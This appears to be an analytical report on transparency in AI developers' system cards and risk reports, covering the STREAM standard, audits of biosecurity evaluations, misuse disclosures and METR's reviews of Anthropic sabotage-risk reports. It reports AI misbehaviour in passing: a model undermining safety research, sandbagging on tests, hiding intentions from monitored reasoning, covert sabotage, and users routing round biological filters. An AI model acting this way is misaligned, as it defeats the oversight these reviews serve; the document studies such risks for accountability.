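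This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a developer can claim that any detail would be hazardous when combined with other information. It would be more convincing if the developer had to tell an independent reviewer what other information it had in mind.

Even from a bare rating, a malicious reader can learn that a search is likely to be worthwhile, and a series of ratings lets them roughly rank models. But people who want to misuse models already compare them by trial and error. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported region had been planning experiments on avian influenza with Claude. All the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help.

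Explaining a safeguard can create more of this hazard than publishing a rating. Anthropic also disclosed that its biological filter had let through most of the work in two cases about venoms and toxins. It had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but this work concerned new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The disclosure could show a malicious user where the filter is weaker. But the two cases are also Anthropic's main evidence for its view that filters are not enough and that only approved users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. A policymaker could not assess that proposal without knowing about the gap.

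### A standard with room for secrets

McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard in August 2025 to set out what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological test. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups and identifies several places where a developer may need to withhold information.

| Group | Criteria | What a developer must report, for example | What it may withhold |
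|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test addresses, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question | Sensitive parts of the sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, and who wrote and graded them | Parts of the grading instructions, and details that would identify graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, its active safeguards, and the prompts and tools | Ways to defeat safeguards, and sensitive elicitation methods |
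| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | No specific exception |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The experts' qualifications, scores and working conditions, or another comparison | No specific exception |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreements | Sensitive details of disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A developer that used human graders, for example, does not have to answer the questions about automated grading. Meeting a criterion's minimum requirement earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns a whole point. McCaslin and colleagues regard a report as adequate for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

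Six of the 28 criteria make allowances for sensitive details, not counting the graders' identities, which are a matter of privacy. Hazards could also arise under other criteria, and a developer can use the same remedy there. It omits the sensitive detail, gives it to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and says so in its report. It also includes that party's statement about the material, called an attestation. A developer that does all this loses no credit for the omission.

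A developer has to provide more outside assurance when readers can see less. It can redact part of a sample question without involving anyone else, because readers can still see what kind of task it is. To withhold a method for defeating safeguards, it must share the method with at least one outside party. If it cannot show how thoroughly it tested a model without revealing sensitive techniques, an outside party should vouch for the testing.

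An attestation helps the public only if someone publishes it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the US government had not released the framework it uses to test new models. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say that a company took part. A developer could therefore give the government every hazardous detail and still leave readers with no statement to rely on.

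The standard covers question sets and similar automated tests, but not uplift trials or expert red-teaming. It also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a badly flawed test and still get full marks if it described the test well enough for readers to find the flaws.

### What the 2025 audit found

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of their time. All three came out before the standard did, so the companies had not been trying to meet it.

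For most tests, two of the three researchers independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because of time constraints. They sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. All three had helped write the standard, so the audit shows how well the reports met the expectations of people who wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently.

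OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google met at most 5 of 19 on any test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. Across all the reports, at least one company partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight that at least one company met in full. None met the other seven. If each company had copied the best practice of the other two, all three would have done much better without publishing anything that a competitor had considered too dangerous to publish.

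Many of the missing details carried no plausible hazard. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When the researchers added human expert scores from published papers to Google's chart, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors Gemini. The expert scores were already public, so repeating them could not have helped an attacker.

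OpenAI could have warned readers of its o3 report that the format of the virology test might hide an improvement, which would have helped them interpret the result and endangered nobody. On a version with one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The first version may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI did say which version it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so the omission was not concealment.

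None of the reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues call this falsification and want developers to register the conditions in advance. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to judge all the evidence together, which makes it hard to set a rule beforehand. That difficulty is reasonable but unrelated to hazard. A developer could publish a provisional list of results that would worry it and explain any later change of mind.

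The hazard only partly justifies two other omissions. No report gave a sample question, perhaps because of security or because future models might learn the answer from the web. Redaction can address the security concern, and publishing one question does little to spoil a whole test. No report fully described elicitation. Some of the missing details, such as the prompts that worked best, might help attackers or competitors. But under the standard, developers should also report ordinary settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, and disclosing these hardly seems dangerous.

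The reasons in these paragraphs are the researchers' guesses, since the companies had not explained their omissions. The researchers also say the companies may simply not have thought to include some details. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules. Hazard is a particularly weak explanation for gaps in the expert comparisons and the statistics, because the standard's writers had asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' testing to identify sensitive criteria, and had then changed or removed those criteria.

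Newer models have since replaced all three in the audit, so its counts don't necessarily describe reports in 2026. No later STREAM scoring appears to be public. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* covers the same three models but uses a looser scale. It rates Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting as highly detailed and Google's as moderately detailed, and finds none for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's reporting could therefore be among the best in the industry while missing more than half of the STREAM criteria on every test. The November 2025 edition covers newer models, including GPT-5, but doesn't use STREAM either.

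The 2026 reports suggest uneven progress on falsification conditions. OpenAI's cutoffs for GPT-6 Astra partly serve as one. According to thezvi, Anthropic still gave none for CB-2 in November 2026, though it could do so without describing any dangerous experiments.

### Names withheld because of uncertain intentions

The omissions in Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 have a different justification. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research: one each on chikungunya virus, avian influenza and orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and two on venoms and toxins. Anthropic withheld the names and countries of the research institutions. It says it also withheld the specific biological agents, but it names the viruses in three of the cases, so it presumably means details such as the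 strains and toxins.

Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and that "We do not assert that they intended harm". Naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The same experiments could lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and Anthropic could not tell which the scientists wanted. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

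Protecting a laboratory from false suspicion is a reason to withhold its name that is separate from both hazard and commerce. The name would not teach anyone to make a weapon, and it is not a trade secret. But if a developer truthfully reported that the laboratory had used Claude, readers might wrongly conclude that it was building a weapon.

Anthropic withholds names only in some cases. Elsewhere in the same report, it accuses Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly copying Claude's abilities, places weapons projects in China, Russia and Yemen, and publishes the web addresses of a deceptive dating network. It was more confident about what those groups were doing. In biology, even naming a country might narrow the search to a few laboratories.

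Despite its doubts, the developer banned the scientists' accounts in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, which it could establish without knowing what they intended. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence for a public accusation, because a mistaken one could end a scientist's career or do worse harm, whereas a mistaken ban takes away access to a product.

Omitting the names still has drawbacks. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official and outside expert who reviewed the report before its release. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a much stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Without names, readers cannot check whether he is right, other scientists cannot compare the projects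 with the laboratories' published work, and the laboratories cannot easily defend themselves. In the chikungunya case, however, where the work was planned for a military research institute, Anthropic shared its findings with the authorities, who can investigate without a public accusation.

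## What an outside reader can and cannot verify

Most readers of a system card have the card, perhaps a paid account with the developer, and whatever other researchers have published. With these they can check some of the developer's claims thoroughly and others not at all. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains both kinds of claim. The two models have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to a small number of vetted partners.

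| Claim in the card | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, so it passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on one of them | By reading: compare the scores with the mark |
| The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions | By rerunning the benchmark with the same model and settings |
| Fable 5 passes the biology requests that its filters catch to an older model | By testing the released model |
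| Mythos 5 did better than earlier Claude models at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble | Not at all, because the data are unpublished |

### Reading a report against itself

Anyone can compare a developer's results with its thresholds, and its summary with its details. The executive summary of Anthropic's June card gives the risk from misaligned behaviour (harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take) as "low", but the risk assessment a few pages later gives it as "very low". In September, Anthropic said in the card for the 5.1 models that it now rated this risk "low rather than very low", because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. So the June rating was presumably "very low", and the summary was loosely worded. Someone who had read only the summary in June would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

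A summary can also be more reassuring than the results behind it. Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Anthropic reported this, but the researchers objected that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

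Readers should also check such criticism against the card. Simula says Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's summary reports the best result so far on an outside benchmark for the same problem. The card covers several prompt injection tests, so each statement may be true of a different test.

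An outside reader can also judge how strongly a published result supports a conclusion. Anthropic's strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be a CB-2 model, able to replace scarce weapons specialists, came from an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

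If the specialists had no advantage, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). So the result fits Anthropic's explanation. But all six pairs had the model, so a reader can't tell whether the specialists would have won without it. With three pairs on each side, one unusually good or bad pair could also have changed the outcome. A reader can raise these doubts because Anthropic published the design.

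The number of questions in a test affects how precisely its score measures a model's true success rate. Suppose a model answers 62% of the questions correctly and the developer's threshold is 70%. If the test has 21 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 79%, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the threshold. If it has 500 questions, the interval runs from 58% to 66%, so the true rate is probably below the threshold.

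For a large test, the margin on either side of the score is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4 percentage points, and halving it takes about four times as many questions. The intervals above use the Wilson formula, which is more accurate for small tests. A reader can calculate the margin whenever the developer publishes *n*, but it only covers chance variation in which questions were on the test, not errors caused by a wrong answer key or a badly written prompt.

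### Rerunning a public benchmark

To repeat a published result, an outsider needs the questions, the model and the test settings, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule.

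Developers' own results were the worst documented. The researchers had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records included none. The database draws partly on leaderboards, so it may lack settings, such as temperature, that a developer published elsewhere. But those settings help readers little if they have to search other documents for them.

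Independent results would partly make up for missing settings, but they are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. The researchers used the same cutoff for every benchmark and did not allow for sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise. They are still a good reason to distrust a lead of one or two points in a developer's chart.

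Safety benchmarks did better by one measure, with 0.8% of their results coming only from the developer, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. This is only mildly reassuring for dangerous capabilities, because the most important tests of those are often private, so outsiders cannot run them.

Simula similarly concluded that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card. Some of these results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, some on large computing budgets, and some on configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface. A well-funded laboratory could pay for the computing but could not buy access to those configurations. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, though it said that Anthropic gave more information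 than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen test material in training.

Anthropic documented some of its private biology tests much better than developers usually document public benchmarks. For many public benchmarks, outsiders can get the questions but not the settings. For its test of predicting virus shells, Anthropic disclosed that each model had one specialised chip, 24 hours of tool use, an allowance of two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), no internet access and eight attempts. An outsider could copy these conditions but couldn't repeat the test without the 1,000 unpublished sequences that the company Dyno Therapeutics supplied for it.

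### Testing the released model

An outsider who gets a released model to do something has shown that the model can do it. A failure is much harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have used a poor prompt, or a filter may have interfered. In June 2026 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objected that undisclosed filters stop evaluators from telling whether a model cannot do a task or the developer has blocked it.

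When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the model had a filter that could limit its effectiveness, without notifying users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the filter in its 319-page card. Evaluators who had read the disclosure knew the filter existed but could not see when it acted. Developers use tests of AI research to judge whether a model could speed up AI development, so a misleadingly low score on these tests would matter.

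Anthropic announced a change the day after the release, with an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and will rarely catch harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard so it could release the model quickly, and it called this "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and that programmers who use the new model through its API would get a reason for each refusal.

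If the notices are reliable, this largely answers Kapoor's objection for that one filter, because evaluators can now tell a blocked request from a failed one. They still do not know how the model would have answered the blocked request, which they need to know to judge its abilities.

Anthropic also rewrote the card's description of the filter and noted this in the change log, but only a section on the model's welfare still describes the original version.

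The visible filters also caused difficulties for outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testing organisations fared with Fable 5. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One used answers from Opus 4.8 wherever Fable 5 refused, and the other counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the substituted answers and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the index would not have noticed the problem.

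Refusals should count as failures when a customer wants to know how useful Fable 5 is, but not when someone wants to know how dangerous the underlying model is. A low biology score for the public version could come from a strict filter on a highly capable model. OpenAI instead counted refusals as correct answers when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its biology thresholds.

Some organisations could not test these models at all. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions. Mythos 5 was not publicly available. Anthropic then shut down both models for every user to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using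 them.

Even when a model is public, limits on how many requests a user can send may keep outsiders from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that providers sometimes replace a model with a compressed or weaker one at busy times without notice, and that outside testers have little ability to detect this. Two laboratories that try to test the same model in different weeks may therefore be testing different ones.

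Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that companies pledge to disclose any hidden intervention in a model's answers prominently, rather than in an obscure section of a model card, and that third parties later verify compliance. Verification is important because customers have no way to know about a filter that produces no notice.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic ran its automated tests about known biological weapons on an earlier version of Mythos 5 that it had trained not to refuse. In a footnote, Anthropic says it expects this version and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities, but it did not compare them directly. Neither was available to the public, so outside researchers could not make the comparison.

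Outsiders also cannot find errors in private tests. While preparing the June card, Anthropic discovered that faulty tool calls, which are the model's requests to use other software, had affected some of its earlier tests of Opus 4.8. It corrected the scores it had already published and said the differences were very minor. Readers learned about the error only because Anthropic found it and chose to report it.

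Readers also cannot tell how many tests a developer ran but left out. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model during training, but unless the card states otherwise, it gives results only for the final one. This is a sensible way to limit the length of a 319-page document, but a developer that dropped an alarming result without saying so would publish a card that looked the same.

Elicitation may be the most important of the hidden conditions. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, collected several examples of its effect on scores. Meta had reported weak performance on some cybersecurity tests, but when other researchers retested the same model with better elicitation, its success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on one attempt at each task. When it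 recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards suggest. It particularly doubts tests of whether a model can act covertly, because models can probably tell that they are being tested, developers may not be getting the models' best performance, and deliberate underperformance might go unnoticed.

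Each of these problems makes a test more likely to miss a dangerous model. A second invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a new model is over a threshold, and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of models below it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are over the threshold and 800 are below, of which the test correctly clears 760.

If the test misses 10% of dangerous models, it also clears 20 of the 200, so 20 of the 780 models it clears are dangerous, or about 3%. If it misses 60%, 120 of the 880 models it clears are dangerous, or about 14%. In general, if the test misses a share *m* of dangerous models, the probability that a cleared model is dangerous is 0.2*m*/(0.2*m* + 0.76).

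In both cases, the reader sees the same statement in the card, that the model is below the threshold. With the better test, that result removes most of the original 20% risk, but with the weaker test it removes less than a third. Developers may not know the miss rate either, since measuring it directly would require a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous. But they know far more than their readers about how hard they tried, and describing that effort would help readers guess which case is closer to the truth.

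### Whether the results support the verdict

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers published test results, often strong ones, and then announced that their models were safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. It described one as nearly saturated, meaning that o3 scored close to the highest level the test could usefully measure. On the others, o3 matched or beat the experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices but had not yet reached that point. Stein-Perlman objected that the results, if anything, suggested the opposite, and that OpenAI did not state what would have changed its conclusion. He made similar objections to Google DeepMind's biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.

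He found the same gap in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its models could not solve professional-level hacking puzzles often enough to be dangerous. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what percentage would be dangerous.

Even a developer that weighs all the evidence together can explain its judgement, and Stein-Perlman thought that doing so should be easy.

By 2026 the critique applies less well to the most detailed reports. Anthropic's June card gives the evidence on both sides of its decision that Mythos 5 is not a CB-2 model. The evidence for CB-2 includes the crop disease exercise, the prediction of virus shells, and the views of experts who called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated. Anthropic considers two weaknesses most disqualifying. The model rarely produced an idea that reviewers thought was new, and it had poor strategic judgement, sometimes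 carrying out plans with flaws it had already detected. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

A reader can disagree with this reasoning, which is an improvement on 2025, but Anthropic still does not say what result would have led to the opposite verdict. It sets thresholds for a "notable" result on its automated tests, but these do not decide the rating. In a task of designing and modelling RNA sequences, the threshold was the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and Mythos 5 passed it. In the virus-shell task, a model had to beat a simple use of a specialised protein model, and every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward did so. Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient", so passing them does not contradict its verdict.

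Anthropic also gives less weight to impressive test results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. This is probably true, but the argument is too flexible because it would apply to any future model with any score. It needs some limit if tests are ever to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's cutoffs for its biology tests answer part of the critique, but OpenAI still has to justify them, because matching a skilled expert on a set of questions does not by itself show how much a model would help an attacker. Google concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Gemini 4 Argon is approaching its first biological threshold. That conclusion needs less justification than a claim of safety would, because it concedes the possibility.

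Developers now often treat their models as dangerous and argue that safeguards make them safe to release. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary protections, it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. Outsiders can partly check the argument about safeguards by trying to break a released model's filters. A single success would disprove a claim that the filters always work, but even many failed attempts would not prove that nobody can break them.

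Outside readers cannot test the protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. Readers have to take its word for that estimate and for its judgement that such states are not currently prioritising such an attempt.

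### How to read silence

Sometimes a report lacks a result that a reader would expect. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. They showed that under certain conditions buyers should treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst sellers will disclose.

The same argument applies to AI developers. Suppose models have risk levels from 1 (safest) to 4, all equally likely. Each developer knows its model's level, can prove it, and wants readers to think the model is as safe as possible. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 2.5, so developers at levels 1 and 2 would do better by disclosing their levels. Readers would then raise their estimate for the silent developers to 3.5, which gives those at level 3 a reason to disclose too. Only developers at level 4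 would remain silent, so readers could infer that a silent developer's model is at level 4.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that this chain breaks when disclosure is costly, for example because it helps a company's competitors. When readers rate the silent group at 3.5, a developer at level 3 gains only half a point by publishing. If the cost of publishing is greater than that gain, the developer stays silent, and readers can no longer tell it from a developer at level 4.

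Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can withhold bad news when readers are unsure whether there is anything to disclose, because readers can't distinguish them from managers who have no news. Similarly, when a developer publishes no result for a test, outsiders can't tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

Information hazards create a similar hiding place, because some developers have a good reason to stay silent whatever they found. Imagine eight developers, two at each risk level, and suppose that hazard prevents one of each pair from publishing anything. The four who cannot speak have an average level of 2.5. The free developers at levels 3 and 4 would look worse if they spoke, so they join the silent group. Readers know that this will happen, and rate the group at the average of its six members:

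(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 6 ≈ 2.83

No developer now has a reason to change course, because those that are free to speak look better by speaking at levels 1 and 2 and by staying silent at levels 3 and 4. But the rating of 2.83 makes a silent developer at level 1 look worse than it is, and one at level 4 look better than it is.

The result depends on what share of developers are silent because disclosure would be hazardous. If that were true of only one developer in ten at each level, level 3 developers who were free to disclose would do so again, and readers would rate the silent group at about 3.54. Silence is therefore more informative when fewer developers can plausibly cite hazard as the reason for it. If a trusted outsider could confirm which claims of hazard were genuine, the other developers could no longer use hazard to explain their silence.

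Among other simplifications, this model assumes that hazard is as likely to prevent disclosure by a safe developer as by a dangerous one. In reality, a worrying finding is more likely to be hazardous to publish. Suppose instead that hazard prevents disclosure by 20% of developers at level 1, 40% at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 80% at level 4, which is still half overall. Readers would then rate the silent group at about 3.09, so level 3 developers who are free to disclose would prefer to do so.

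The model also assumes that a developer can prove whatever it discloses. A developer cannot prove results from private questions or unreleased versions, so one at level 4 could claim to be at level 2. Real developers can also disclose only part of a result, such as a rating without a score, or a score without the number of questions. And they don't always want to look safe, because a high score for hacking may alarm a regulator but attract a customer who needs to test its own defences.

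Some omissions are unintentional. As Reed and colleagues suggested, a company may simply not think to include a detail, so a reader who took every omission as a sign that the company was hiding something would often be wrong.

Comparing a report with the developer's earlier reports and with competitors' reports can help a reader tell these cases apart. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A company is unlikely to withhold details it used to publish because they are hazardous, so a reader may reasonably ask what changed. Competitors may also publish the kind of detail that a developer withholds, as Google did with its confidence intervals.

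Neither comparison helps if the developer avoided bad news by never running the test. Dye's model does not cover this case, because the manager in it does not choose whether to have information. A developer could remove this doubt by publishing a list of planned tests before starting, so that readers could notice missing results. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

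## Reviewers who see the withheld material

The STREAM standard proposes that outsiders who have seen withheld details vouch for them. The best-documented attestations of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times between October 2025 and November 2026. Most of this work concerns models that act against their developer's wishes or speed up AI research, rather than models that help people make weapons. Anthropic withheld evidence on those subjects too, so the reviews are a good test of how far an attestation can replace publication.

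### Four tests for a redaction

The first review covered a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in summer 2025. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR applied four tests:

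- Scope: what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave in public?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text, and METR confirmed this. Readers needed that confirmation because they could not rule out unmarked redactions themselves.

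Anthropic said it made redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted passages fell into these categories, though its own explanation was mostly that the details would plausibly benefit competitors. METR considers commercial secrecy a legitimate interest, so its approval of a redaction does not mean that the passage was dangerous.

Two of the redacted items did affect METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. Anthropic used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The other item described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but recommended summarising them, and the final report describes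 the kind of information METR had received.

METR's view that the low risk rating also applied to Opus 4.1 rested on withheld material, so readers cannot check it themselves. METR relied on Anthropic for part of it, because it could not directly verify the compute estimates.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no other information researchers would consider essential. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

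Anthropic changed at least one answer when METR asked for details. It had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that researchers read. After investigating, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Readers of the public version could not have prompted this correction because the original answer was never public.

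METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence. If one in five of the employees who knew the subject would have contradicted an answer, a single interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

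In March 2026, METR applied the same four tests to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* counts five redactions, each with a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR found the labels mostly fair but corrected two. One passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The public safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security, which its label left out.

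METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

Besides the five redactions, the report left out some facts that Anthropic gave METR in answer to its more than two dozen questions. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them, and that people had checked these and thought they looked no more worrying than the rest. It also said that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, so the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly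 more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

Readers know about both problems because METR mentioned them in its review. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have included each private answer in the report, so its favourable verdict on the five redactions does not cover those answers.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms the revisions resolved. If METR had published only the second review, the original report would have seemed sounder than it was.

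### Omissions without a mark

METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR did not assess any redactions in this review because Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any.

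Yet the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up, and a staff survey. Anthropic showed METR some of this material, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A section with no marked redactions can therefore depend more on hidden evidence than a report with five. Readers who see a marked redaction at least know where to ask a question. When a report only summarises a survey, readers may not realise that seeing the questions and answers could change their view of it.

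Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the most important evidence was a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic asked them whether the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote in its risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

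The system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed that five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Three thought it likely that the model could reach this level, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers.

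METR later learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, although it said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR had repeated the mistake in March, when it was already reviewing Anthropic's unredacted report. An outsider with privileged access can still pass on an error if it sees a summary instead of the original answers.

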